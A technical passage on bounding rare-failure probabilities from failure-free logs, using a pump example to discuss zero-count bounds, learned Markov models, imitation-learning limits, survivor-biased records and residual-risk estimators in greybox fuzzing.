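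The same growth applies to any property that a finite run settles, such as "at least two sensor restarts within 100 steps". Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, study Markov chains in which an observer sees only a label for each state. They call two states ε-bisimilar if the states have the same label and each can imitate the other's next step up to an error of ε. More precisely, for any set of successors of one state, the other must move to matching successors with at least the same probability minus ε, and the matching successors must be ε-bisimilar in turn. The probability of any property settled within $k$ steps then differs between the two states by at most

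$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

No smaller limit holds in general, as the pump shows. If the learned model predicts the three recorded outcomes in the right proportions, ε equals the rupture probability $p$, and the real pump's chance of surviving $k$ steps is lower than the model's by exactly $1-(1-p)^k$.

Bian and Abate also relate this difference to how well an observer can tell two models apart. If a fair coin decides whether the observer sees a run of the real pump or of the learned model, the best possible guess about which one it was is right 55% of the time after 1,000 steps and 82% after 10,000.

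Bian and Abate show that under a looser definition of similarity used in other papers, a reachability probability can be wrong by almost 1 after two steps, however small ε is.

Over an infinite horizon, the bound is 1 if the system keeps returning to the state and $u > 0$, because $(1-u)^H$ falls to 0 as $H$ grows. A longer log therefore doesn't lower this bound without an assumption such as a minimum transition probability.

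One such state makes the limit 1 for every state in its end component, because a policy can get from any state in the component to any other with probability 1. If one of a thousand states might have an exit to failure, the worst-case policy keeps returning to it until the failure happens.

The engineer can still give a useful lower bound on the average lifetime. If the rupture probability is at most $u$ per step, the pump lasts at least $1/u$ steps on average. After a log of 1,000 steps with no ruptures, this bound is 334 steps, while the true average is 10,000. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the rupture-free log.

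### Counting runs instead of steps

An engineer who can restart the system can treat each complete run as one trial. If $N$ runs under a fixed policy all end without failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about $3/N$ on the failure probability of a run. The runs have to be independent, but the steps within a run don't. The engineer doesn't need to know the states or list the possible transitions, as long as they can recognise a failed run.

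For the pump, counting runs gives the same limit as counting steps. $N$ clean runs of $H$ steps contain $NH$ clean steps. Counting steps gives the limit $1-\delta^{H/(NH)}$, which equals $1-\delta^{1/N}$, the zero-count bound for $N$ runs. The 3 million clean steps are therefore equivalent to 299 clean runs of 10,000 steps.

The two methods differ when the model has several states. Suppose a run visits each of $S$ states once, and the system can fail in any of them. To bound all $S$ failure probabilities together, the engineer divides δ among them, which gives each a limit of about $\ln(S/\delta)/N$. Adding them up gives a limit for the whole run of

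$$\frac{S\ln(S/\delta)}{N}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, $S = 20$ and δ = 0.05, the model's limit is 1.2%, which is 40 times the direct limit of 0.03% from the same data. Adding the limits for 20 states raises it by a factor of 20, and dividing δ among the states raises it by a factor of 2.

The higher limit allows for all 20 states having failure probabilities at their individual limits. Each limit is reasonable for one state considered alone, but if all 20 probabilities were that high, the chance of 10,000 clean runs would be about $10^{-52}$, so the data practically exclude this combination.

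While no run has failed, the engineer can avoid this loss by treating the states together. If state $s$ has failure probability $p_s$, all the runs are clean with probability

$$\prod_s(1-p_s)^N.$$

The engineer can therefore exclude every combination of failure probabilities for which this product is below δ. In the remaining combinations, any one state can have a failure probability of 0.03%, but all 20 can't have it at once, so the limit for the whole run is again 0.03%. An ordinary interval model can't express this constraint, because it has a separate range for each transition and the checker takes the worst value from every range.

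### What a model can do with the same data

A direct limit applies only to the policy and horizon that the engineer tested. Suppose the 20-state system has two actions in each state, and both lead to the same next state unless the system fails. There are $2^{20}$ policies, just over a million, but only 40 state-action pairs. The engineer can cover all the pairs with 10,000 runs that always use the first action and 10,000 that always use the second. If no run fails, the interval model's limit is 1.3% for every policy, including those that mix the two actions. Testing every policy directly, with 10,000 runs each, would take more than ten billion runs.

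A model also helps with horizons longer than the recorded runs. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) mentions infinite-horizon properties as an advantage of learned models, because simulations only produce finite runs. The advantage is small for a rare failure from a state that recurs, because the checker can only return 0 or an upper limit of 1. For a run of any finite length, an engineer can calculate a limit from the log of "running", but the limit soon becomes too high to be useful as the run gets longer.

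Known structure can reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Meggendorfer and colleagues treat some parts of a model as "fragments". They follow the system through a fragment and record only the exit, so a whole path counts as one large step and the transitions inside don't need separate estimates. If the system has a choice of actions inside the fragment, each combination of choices needs its own estimate. They therefore count the probabilities to estimate with and without the fragment, and use it only if the number is lower.

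Counting whole runs is an extreme case of this method. If the 20-state system has no choice of actions, the whole run is a single fragment with two exits, success and failure, and one estimate is enough. With two actions in each state, the same fragment would need a separate estimate for each of roughly a million policies, so the step-by-step model is better.

The simplest fragments merge a state with its only predecessor. On Meggendorfer and colleagues' benchmarks, this alone reduced the required number of samples by a factor of 1.23 on average and 2.01 at most. The savings are much larger if the analyst knows which property matters, because many transition probabilities then have no effect on the answer. With all their improvements combined, Meggendorfer and colleagues matched the precision of the standard method, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to every transition, using at most half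 the data, and in some cases less than a hundredth. These figures assume the analyst knows the graph.

### Learned models compared with direct sampling

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning a model gives better answers than statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and counts how many satisfy the property. They used six systems, mostly communication protocols, from the PRISM model checker's benchmark suite, and a set of randomly generated Markov chains. The true models were available, so PRISM could calculate the right answers.

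They compared two ways of learning a model, both of which find the states by merging recorded histories. One is an existing algorithm, AALERGIA, which merges histories that pass the same kind of similarity test used in the algorithm of Mao and colleagues. The other is a genetic algorithm, proposed by Wang and colleagues, that searches the possible mergers for a model that fits the data well without having too many states.

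Each method had the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The genetic algorithm was more accurate than AALERGIA on most systems, but direct sampling was significantly more accurate than either. The learned models did well on systems with few states, such as random chains of eight states, but could be far off on larger ones. In some cases, the error went up and down as the data grew, so an engineer who didn't know the right answer couldn't have told when to stop.

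Both approaches failed on rare events. In one protocol, the properties had such low probabilities that the recorded runs were unlikely to include any that satisfied them, so the learned models returned 0 and direct sampling was also ineffective. Wang and colleagues measured error relative to the true probability, which makes the error of a 0 estimate 100% however rare the event is. They left this protocol and two others out of their plots of accuracy over time, so the plots don't show how either approach performs on rare failures.

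One of the others was a protocol for electing a leader among several computers. The true probability of success within a given number of rounds jumps as the number of rounds increases, but the learned models predicted a smooth rise and were far off at three, four and five rounds. Direct sampling gave the right answers. In the third protocol, the property involved dozens of integer variables, and learning a model would have taken days. After Wang and colleagues simplified the recorded runs by hand, learning took seconds, but they say choosing the right simplification is hard in general.

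Learning was the only option for two other systems, a set of gene-regulation models and a working water purification testbed, because the researchers couldn't restart them often enough for direct sampling. They learned models of three of the testbed's sensors from one long recording and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the actual readings was more than 0.97. This is good evidence that the models predict ordinary operation, but not that they include rare faults, because a fault that occurs on neither day has no effect on the score.

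The experiments don't isolate the earlier example's factor of 40. That calculation assumes the states are known and gives both methods the same runs, whereas Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time and made the learning algorithms find the states. Computing time also matters less when the runs come from a physical machine, because collecting them usually takes most of the effort.

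*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that simulation becomes slow or inaccurate when the event is rare. Exhaustive model checking avoids this problem but becomes difficult when there are too many states. It also handles rare events correctly only if the model is right, and a model learned by counting transitions may not be.

### Choosing a policy from the learned model

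A direct limit is valid for a policy the engineer chose before doing the test runs. Engineers often use a learned model to find a good policy, and this search favours actions whose failures happen to be missing from the data.

Suppose a pump has ten speed settings, all with a rupture probability of 0.001 per step. The engineer logs 1,000 steps at each setting, installing a new pump after every rupture. Each log has a 37% chance of containing no ruptures, so the chance that at least one of the ten contains none is 99%. The learned model gives any setting with no logged ruptures a rupture probability of 0. An optimiser that minimises the predicted rupture probability therefore chooses such a setting, and the model predicts that the pump will never rupture. The true probability that it ruptures within the next 1,000 steps is 63%.

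The observed frequency is correct on average for a setting chosen in advance. But the optimiser picks the lowest of ten frequencies, which is nearly always too low. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Uneven testing makes the problem worse. Suppose one setting has a true rupture probability of 0.01% per step and has ruptured once in 10,000 steps. Another has a true rupture probability of 1% per step, but the engineer has tried it for only 100 steps. There is a 37% chance that the second setting has no recorded ruptures, in which case the optimiser selects it even though it is 100 times as likely to rupture at each step.

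In a larger model, the optimiser makes a choice like this in every state. Suppose a run visits 20 states once each, every state has ten actions, and every action has a failure probability of 0.001 and 1,000 recorded trials. There is an 81% probability that every state has at least one action with no recorded failures. The optimiser can then choose those actions and calculate a failure probability of zero for the run, when the true probability is 2%.

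The engineer can prevent this by using limits that hold for all actions at once, since they also hold for whichever action the optimiser selects. With ten settings, the limit for a setting with 1,000 clean steps is 0.53%, the same as for any ten transitions. If the optimiser minimises the upper limit instead of the estimated probability, a setting with only 100 clean steps no longer has an advantage, because its limit is 5.2%.

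The engineer can also let the optimiser use the learned model without restriction and then test the chosen policy on $N$ new runs. The policy is fixed before these runs begin, so the rule of three applies without correction. If the policy fails and the engineer tests another one, each test needs its own share of δ.

### Missing mass in imitation learning

A related problem arises in imitation learning, where a learner sees recordings of an expert's actions but not the rewards for them, and tries to do about as well as the expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, repeats the expert's action in every state that appears in the recordings, but has nothing to copy in other states.

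In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the missing mass to calculate how much reward this loses. (They are a different team from the Rajaraman and colleagues who studied the error of the Good-Turing estimator.) They consider $N$ recorded runs of $H$ steps in a system with $S$ states, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, but may take a different action in that state at another step. A state therefore counts as seen at step $t$ only if some recorded run was in it at that step.

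At each step $t$, the $N$ runs provide $N$ independent draws of the state. The missing mass at that step is the probability that the expert, in a new run, is in a state where none of the recorded runs was. Its expected value is at most $4S/(9N)$. (Berend and Kontorovich's limit would lower the constant from 4/9, or 0.444, to $1/e$, or 0.368.) Adding this up over $H$ steps, the probability that a new run ever enters an unseen state is at most $4SH/(9N)$. Until then the learner does exactly what the expert would do. After that it can lose at most the $H$ units of reward available in a whole run, so the expected loss is at most

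$$\frac49\cdot\frac{SH^2}{N}.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of opportunities to meet an unseen state, as in the limit $Hu$ for the pump, and the other comes from the reward that the learner can lose afterwards. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recorded runs, the limit is 8.9 out of a possible 100 units. Runs twice as long would need four times as many recordings for the same limit.

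Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their example has one common state, $S-2$ rare states with probability $1/(N+1)$ each, and a bad state with no reward. As long as the learner copies the expert, each step draws a new state at random from the common and rare states. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the learner stays for the rest of the run. The distribution of these draws is nearly the one that maximizes the expected missing mass for a known number of outcomes. A learner that meets an unseen rare state has to guess the expert's action, and it loses all the remaining reward if it guesses wrong.

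Asking the expert for advice during the runs doesn't help in this example. A learner that departs from the expert's action ends up in the bad state and learns nothing more, so it learns most by copying the expert, which produces the same data as a recording of the expert.

Knowing the transition probabilities helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case splits the recordings in half. The learner copies the expert in every state where the first half shows what to do. In the other states, it chooses actions so that runs visiting states missing from the first half would have the same state and action frequencies as such runs in the second half. The expected loss is then at most of order $SH^{3/2}/N$, and no method can do better than order $SH/N$ in the worst case.

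The factor $H^2$ depends on the expert being free to act differently in the same state at different steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the factor falls to $H$ if the expert's action depends only on the state. In Rajaraman and colleagues' example, the learner would then need only one visit to a rare state, at any step, to learn what to do there at every step. The recordings would contain $NH$ useful draws instead of $N$ for each step, and the learner would almost certainly have seen all the rare states.

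For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a known finite set $\Pi$, Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss (which selects the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable) loses at most

$$\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where $R$ is the largest total reward for a run. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are $2^{20}$ policies that depend only on the state. For 100 steps, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4 of 100 units.

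The proof avoids the extra factor of $H$ by using the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, rather than adding up mistakes at separate steps. That probability is the same whether the learner or the expert controls the system, so the bound adds nothing further for mistakes that take the learner into unfamiliar states. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the run.

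If the expert chooses actions at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with $H^2$ in the worst case, even when the action probabilities depend only on the state.

For a safety check, the reward can be 1 for a run without failure and 0 otherwise. Then $R$ is 1, and the bound no longer depends on the length of the run, provided the set of possible policies doesn't grow with it. The formula only compares the learner with the expert, who may also fail. If all 10,000 recorded runs were without failure, the engineer can bound the expert's failure probability with the zero-count bound and add the bound on the learner's extra risk. With half of δ = 0.05 given to each bound, the expert's is 0.04% and the learner's extra risk is at most 1.46%, for a total of 1.5%. Nearly all of this total comes from the learner's possible mistakes in copying the expert. The engineer could get a tighter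 bound by testing the finished policy directly.

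## When absence from the data says little about the risk

Every bound so far uses $(1-p)^n$ as the probability that $n$ samples miss a transition, which assumes that each sample independently had the same chance $p$ of showing it. Earlier sections explained that this reasoning can fail when an interval meant for one sample size is checked repeatedly, or when the steps of a single run depend on each other. A log can also contain no failures because many of its steps had little or no chance of recording one. An engineer who knows why can often correct the bound.

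### States the run never visited

Suppose the pump switches to backup power once in 2,000 steps on average. A log of 1,000 steps has a 61% chance of never showing the pump on backup power. In such a log, $n$ is 0 for a rupture on backup power, and $(1-p)^0 = 1$ for every $p$, so the upper limit on $p$ is 1. The 1,000 steps on mains power don't lower it, because they are samples of a different state-action pair.

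The engineer can still bound how often the pump enters the unvisited state. The engineer can name the switch to backup power in advance, and if that transition never occurred in 1,000 steps, its probability is at most 0.299% per step. The pump can't rupture on backup power without switching first, so the probability of such a rupture within 10 steps is at most 2.95%, even if backup power always destroys the pump. This bound no longer applies if the operator runs the pump on backup power during repairs, because the pump then starts in the unvisited state.

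### Failures missing from the record

A rupture may cut the power to the logger before it can write the entry. If this happens in a share $c$ of all ruptures, each step adds a recorded rupture with probability $p(1-c)$, and the log contains none with probability $(1-p(1-c))^n$. Setting this equal to δ gives

$$p \le \frac{1-\delta^{1/n}}{1-c} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-c)}$$

for δ = 0.05.

| Share of ruptures lost | Upper limit after 1,000 steps with no recorded rupture |
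|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 50% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% |

A log without ruptures contains no information about $c$, so the engineer has to measure it separately. They could, for example, simulate 60 ruptures by cutting the power as a rupture would. If the logger records all 60, and each of the two bounds gets half of δ, then $c$ is at most 6.0% and the rupture probability is at most 0.39%.

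*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) distinguishes logs that lack whole runs, logs that lack events within a run, and logs that lack details of an event. Knowledge of the process can reveal a missing event. In the paper's example, every run must start with a particular event, so a run that starts with any other event is missing its beginning. Similarly, if every run of the pump must end with a shutdown entry, the engineer can tell that a run without one is incomplete. But the engineer can't detect that a whole run is missing unless somebody kept a separate count of the runs.

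Operators can also keep failures out of the log by preventing them. If an operator stops the pump whenever it makes a strange noise, the zero-count bound is valid for the pump and operator together, but not for a pump that runs unattended. A cautious engineer can count every such stop as a rupture. With five stops in 1,000 steps, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit rises from 0.30% to 1.05%.

### Records that only survivors can read

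Suppose each pump contains its own logger, and any rupture destroys the logger. An engineer who collects the logs of the surviving pumps finds no ruptures, whatever the value of $p$. The engineer can still bound the risk by also counting the pumps installed. If the engineer installed 100 pumps for 1,000 steps each and can recover only 90 logs, up to ten pumps may have ruptured. Counting all ten as ruptures gives a 95% upper limit of 16% on the rupture probability over 1,000 steps.

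If a catastrophe kills everyone who could have studied it, nobody is left to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that people therefore tend to underestimate such risks. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed the argument in 2010 and called the effect an "anthropic shadow".

The argument follows from the formula for lost records. Suppose a catastrophe occurs in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among the histories in which somebody is left to look back, the share that contain a catastrophe is

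$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from the frequency in their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As $Q$ approaches 0, so does that frequency, whatever $P$ is.

Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record has no such bias. The answer depends on whether survival is itself evidence, which philosophers dispute. If $p$ is the chance of extinction per period, humanity survives $n$ periods with probability $(1-p)^n$, so someone who counts their own existence as evidence can use the ordinary zero-count bound. The bound doesn't apply for someone who takes their existence as given, because a past without extinction then has probability 1 for every $p$.

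Other evidence can avoid the dispute. The 2005 paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic events that could destroy whole planets. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. Earth formed relatively late, which gives an upper limit of about one such event per billion years without using Earth's survival as evidence.

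An engineer has this problem only if a failure would also remove the person who reads the log. Otherwise, someone can detect the failures by counting the missing pumps.

### Conditions that many samples share

Suppose the pump ruptures at once if the water at its inlet is freezing, and never otherwise. The engineer tests it in ten sessions of 100 steps, each on a different day, and the water never freezes. The log has 1,000 steps but only ten independent samples of the weather. If a fraction $q$ of days are freezing, the probability that none of the ten sessions falls on a freezing day is $(1-q)^{10}$, so the 95% upper limit on $q$ is 26%. Treating all 1,000 steps as independent would give a limit of 0.3%, which is far too low.

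An engineer who wrongly treats the steps as independent gets a limit of 0.299% per step. Over a new session of 100 steps, this compounds to 26%, which happens to be the right limit. But the engineer would also put the risk at the first step of a new session at no more than 0.3%, when the data are consistent with a risk as high as 26%.

If the condition is less deadly, the data reveal even less about how common it is. Let the rupture probability be $r$ per step on freezing days. With $k$ sessions of $m$ steps each, the limit becomes

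$$q \le \frac{1-\delta^{1/k}}{1-(1-r)^m}.$$

With $r = 0.01$, the denominator is 0.63 and the limit on $q$ rises to 41%. With $r = 0.001$, the formula gives more than 100%, so ten sessions without a rupture place no limit on the frequency of freezing days.

Longer sessions can't bring the limit on $q$ below 26%. The engineer needs either more days or a deliberate test in freezing water. In that test, 1,000 independent steps without a rupture would put the upper limit on the risk in freezing water at 0.30% per step. Manufacturing batches create the same problem. If 50 pumps come from one batch and none ruptures, the engineer has sampled only one batch, so the upper limit on the share of defective batches is 95%.

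### Dangerous states merged with safe ones

A hidden condition can also change within a run. Suppose the state "running" covers both sound and worn bearings, and the bearings are worn in 1% of the steps. The rupture probability per step is 1% when they are worn and 0 when they are sound, so it averages 0.01%, the same as for the pump in the running example.

Worn bearings stay worn, so a pump whose bearings are already worn has a 63% chance of rupturing within 100 steps. A model with one merged state and the correct average predicts 1%. The merged state would give the right answer for this pump if wear came and went at random from one step to the next.

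Merging can also overstate the risk. If 1% of pumps leave the factory with worn bearings and the rest never wear out, about 1% of all pumps rupture within 10,000 steps, but the merged model predicts 63%.

To bound the rupture probability in the dangerous sub-state, the engineer has to know the share $w$ of steps that fall in it. The average rupture probability is at least $w$ times the probability in the sub-state, so dividing a limit on the average by $w$ gives a limit for the sub-state. With $w$ = 1%, the pump's limit rises from 0.30% to 30%. Even this limit assumes that the worn steps were independent samples. If they all came from one pump, the engineer also has to allow for their shared condition.

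An algorithm that learns the states by merging similar histories, like that of Mao and colleagues, can easily fail to learn a separate state for worn bearings. A log of 1,000 steps contains about ten steps with worn bearings, and there is a 90% chance that none of them ends in a rupture. If none does, and wear has no other visible effect, the log contains nothing that would let the algorithm distinguish those steps from the rest.

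### Systems that change and adversaries

If the rupture probability changes from step to step, a log without ruptures limits only the average probability over the logged steps. For the pump, that average is at most 0.299%. To bound the risk at later steps, the engineer needs an assumption about how fast it can grow. If wear can raise the probability to at most ten times its average during the test, the limit for later steps is 3.0%. If the engineer replaced the casing after step 900 and can't show that the new one is at least as strong, only the last 100 steps count, and the limit is 2.95%.

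An attacker can choose the one case that the tests missed. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2023) used random inputs to estimate how likely a program is to reach a given state. One of their test programs fails only if its input is exactly 1,000. A random 32-bit number has one chance in about 4.3 billion of causing that failure, but an attacker who can read the code can enter 1,000 deliberately. After about two million random inputs without a failure, the smoothed estimate of the failure probability was one in a million, the same as for programs that can't fail.

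Security testers often use fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a Good-Turing estimate from such a test applies only to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's.

A model should represent the adversary's choices as actions instead of chance events, as in the stochastic games that Ashok and colleagues analysed. Each action then needs its own samples. If nobody has tested an action, the upper limit on the probability of any transition from it is 1, as with the pump on backup power.

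### Tests that adapt to what they find

Fuzzing is also the best-measured example of sampling that adapts to its results. A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. A blackbox fuzzer uses the same seeds throughout, while a greybox fuzzer tracks which code each input runs and adds an input to its seeds if it reaches new code.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as species discovery. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and its species is the behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes through the code. The Good-Turing estimator then gives the discovery probability, the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour. If the testing tools can recognise a vulnerability and none has appeared, the first one would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't exceed the discovery probability. Böhme ran a greybox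 fuzzer on six security-critical programs for 8.2 months in total and reported reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later contradicted this result in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. They attribute this to adaptive bias, which arises because the probability of finding a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

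Suppose a bug lies behind a check that few inputs pass, and an input made from the original seeds triggers the bug with probability 1 in a million. After a million inputs without a crash, the fuzzer finds an input that passes the check and adds it to the seeds. Inputs made from this new seed trigger the bug with probability 1 in 1,000, and the fuzzer uses the seed half the time, so the next input triggers the bug with probability about 1 in 2,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is correct for the inputs already tried but about 167 times too low for the next one.

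The simplest correction is to count only the inputs generated since the last new seed. After another 1,000 inputs without a crash, the limit is 0.3%, which is above the true value. Each restart of the count needs its own share of δ, and the limit again applies only until the next new seed. In *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, Liyanage (2021) reports a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign gets longer, under assumptions he considers realistic.

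Böhme and his co-authors proposed two corrections. Their Reset estimator counts singletons only in the latest part of the campaign, after the fuzzer added its last seed or last few seeds. Their Mean Local estimator keeps separate counts for each seed. If the fuzzer has made $n_t$ inputs from seed $t$, and $\Phi_{1,t}$ pieces of code appear exactly once among them, the local estimate is

$$\frac{\Phi_{1,t}}{n_t}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{n_t+2} \text{ if there are no singletons.}$$

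The overall estimate is the average of the per-seed estimates, weighted by how likely the fuzzer is to use each seed next. An unused seed gets the value 1, which matches the limit for an unvisited state.

A learned MDP has separate counts for each state-action pair, and the distribution over a pair's successors stays the same however the test program chooses its actions. The program may therefore choose its next action by any rule based on past results, and the zero-count bound remains valid for each pair with its own $n$. Adaptive bias appears only if the engineer pools steps from different pairs, or if the model's states omit something that the test program is changing.

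### How large the errors are

The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high for software, because one input may execute many new pieces of code at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, a method that Ma and Chao introduced in 1993 for characters in Chinese poems. This estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. An engineer would need the same correction if one fault on the pump triggered 50 new alarm codes.

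They tested the method on eight programs with 20 blackbox campaigns of 24 hours each. To measure the true discovery probability at each point, they ran the fuzzer on as many more inputs as it had already run and counted how many reached new code. The table gives averages per million inputs for five of the programs.

| Program | Discovery probability | Error of Good-Turing | Error of the new method |
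|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 101 | 1,020 | 17 |
| Libxml2 | 295 | 413 | 31 |
| Freetype2 | 54 | 145 | 9.4 |
| Libpng | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Zlib | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The discovery probability is only an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, since most newly reached code is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, Good-Turing's average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true risk, and the new method's was 39 to 348 times. Lee and Böhme's figures show an improvement by a factor of 3 to 20, although they describe it as one to two orders of magnitude.

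If a campaign has no singletons, they set the count to 1 so the estimate is never 0. For the first pump, the estimate would be 0.1%. This is above the true value of 0.01%, but it is only a third of the rule-of-three limit and is not a 95% confidence bound.

Adaptive sampling caused much larger errors. In greybox campaigns on the same eight programs, the Reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average (all averages here are geometric means), and by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Mean Local was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or about 33 when Lee and Böhme combined it with their new way of counting. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too high is better than one that is too low, but neither version of Mean Local comes with an error probability.

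The result for Reset may reflect a flaw in the formula. As Lee and Böhme print it, the formula divides the number of singletons in the latest part of the campaign by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. That alone would make the estimate far too low whenever the latest part is short. If their program does the same, the experiment doesn't show that restarting the count is a bad idea.

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) corrected for adaptive bias differently. They cut the campaign into short overlapping stretches, within which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffled the order of the results in each. The shuffled stretches behave roughly like blackbox campaigns, so the usual estimators apply to them. Shorter stretches have less adaptive bias but also contain less data. On logarithmic scales, the estimates fall roughly on a straight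 line, which the researchers extended to predict how fast the fuzzer would find new code later. On four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of an existing method's.

An engineer could shuffle a pump's log in the same way if wear is slow, but shuffling a stretch without ruptures cannot add one. The straight line also describes the discovery of many pieces of code, and it gives no reason to expect a single isolated failure to follow it.

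Other researchers have suggested waiting until the number of elements seen once, $\Phi_1$, equals the number seen twice, $\Phi_2$. They claim that adaptive bias is then negligible and that at most $\Phi_1$ elements are unseen. If all elements are equally likely and each has appeared $\lambda$ times on average, the expected numbers seen zero, one and two times are proportional to 1, $\lambda$ and $\lambda^2/2$. The last two are equal at $\lambda = 2$, where the expected number seen once is twice the expected number unseen. The rule fails for the first pump, whose outcomes have unequal probabilities. Its log has no outcomes seen once or twice, so $\Phi_1 = \Phi_2 = 0$, but the rupture is still unseen.

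*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the rule, written before the team collected results. They will compare greybox and blackbox campaigns on real programs, and also use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that not knowing this amount has held back the whole field.

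### Estimating the risk in unvisited parts of a graph

Lee and Böhme's 2023 study comes closest to a learned transition model, because it uses a program's graph to estimate the probability of reaching a state that no sample has reached. For each path to the target, the method starts at the last visited state and smooths the probability of leaving it in the unseen direction, with an added constant of 2. It then assumes that all successors of each later state are equally likely. Finally, it multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results.

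Suppose all 1,000 runs visited one state but never took a particular exit from it. The estimate for that exit is 2/1,004, or 0.2%. If only three of the runs visited another state and none took a particular exit from it, the estimate is $0.003 \times 2/7$, or 0.09%. (Lee and Böhme print 0.06% because they use 10 instead of 7 in the denominator.) The second estimate depends on both how often runs visit the state and how little data there is about its exits.

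Tests of the method used ten programs with 63 to 27,521 basic blocks (stretches of code without branches). The target was usually the statement that greybox fuzzers most often found last. Each estimator received either 0.1% or 10% of the inputs needed, on average, to reach the target once.

| Estimator | Typical error factor at 0.1% of the inputs | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Using the graph | 59 | 8 |
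| Smoothing without the graph | 1,000 | 19 |
| Good-Turing | 47,000 | 257 |

Good-Turing does badly partly because it estimates the total probability of all unseen states, when the target is just one of them. Lee and Böhme obtained no Good-Turing estimate when a sample had no singletons.

The study doesn't measure adaptive bias, because Lee and Böhme averaged the results of several greybox campaigns to get a fixed frequency for each statement. They then multiplied this frequency by the number of inputs and rounded down, which also removed most of the random variation found in a real log. The results therefore show that a known graph can improve an estimate under stable conditions, but not how often the estimate would be too low in practice. For the first pump, the method would estimate the rupture probability at 0.2%, 20 times the true value, because of the added constant.

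### Measuring whether an event log is complete

Process mining learns models of procedures, such as order handling, from event logs. Researchers in this field use species estimates to judge whether a log is long enough. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) defines completeness as the number of different behaviours observed divided by the estimated total, which it calculates with Chao's formula. It also estimates coverage, which is 1 minus the missing mass.

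The second pump's log contains 30 fault codes, of which 12 appear once and three appear twice. Chao's formula estimates that another 24 codes have not been seen. By that estimate, the log contains 56% of the codes, but its estimated coverage is 98.8% because the missing codes are rare. The engineer needs the coverage figure to judge how often new codes will appear, but neither figure shows whether a missing code is dangerous.

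The first pump's log has no singletons, so both measures are 100% even though the rupture is missing. The 2025 paper warns that small samples can falsely appear complete in this way and recommends collecting more data. More data helps when many rare behaviours are possible, but when there is one isolated failure, a longer log looks just as complete until that failure happens.

*Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2021) estimates how well a learned model describes future runs. It uses the bootstrap, which treats the recorded data as a stand-in for the real system and draws new samples from it. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions in process mining, the estimate becomes more accurate as the quality of the log improves. The bootstrap can show how much a model depends on the runs in the log, but resampling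 the first pump's log never produces a rupture.

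## Bounding events rarer than the sample size can show

A log of $n$ steps without a rupture can't by itself justify an upper limit on the rupture probability $p$ far below $1/n$, because a method that always claimed such a limit would be wrong too often. If a method stated after every rupture-free log that $p$ is at most $0.1/n$, and the true value were slightly higher, the statement would be false in about 90% of tests.

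| Limit on the probability per step | Clean steps needed for 95% confidence | Test time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 8.3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 3.5 days |
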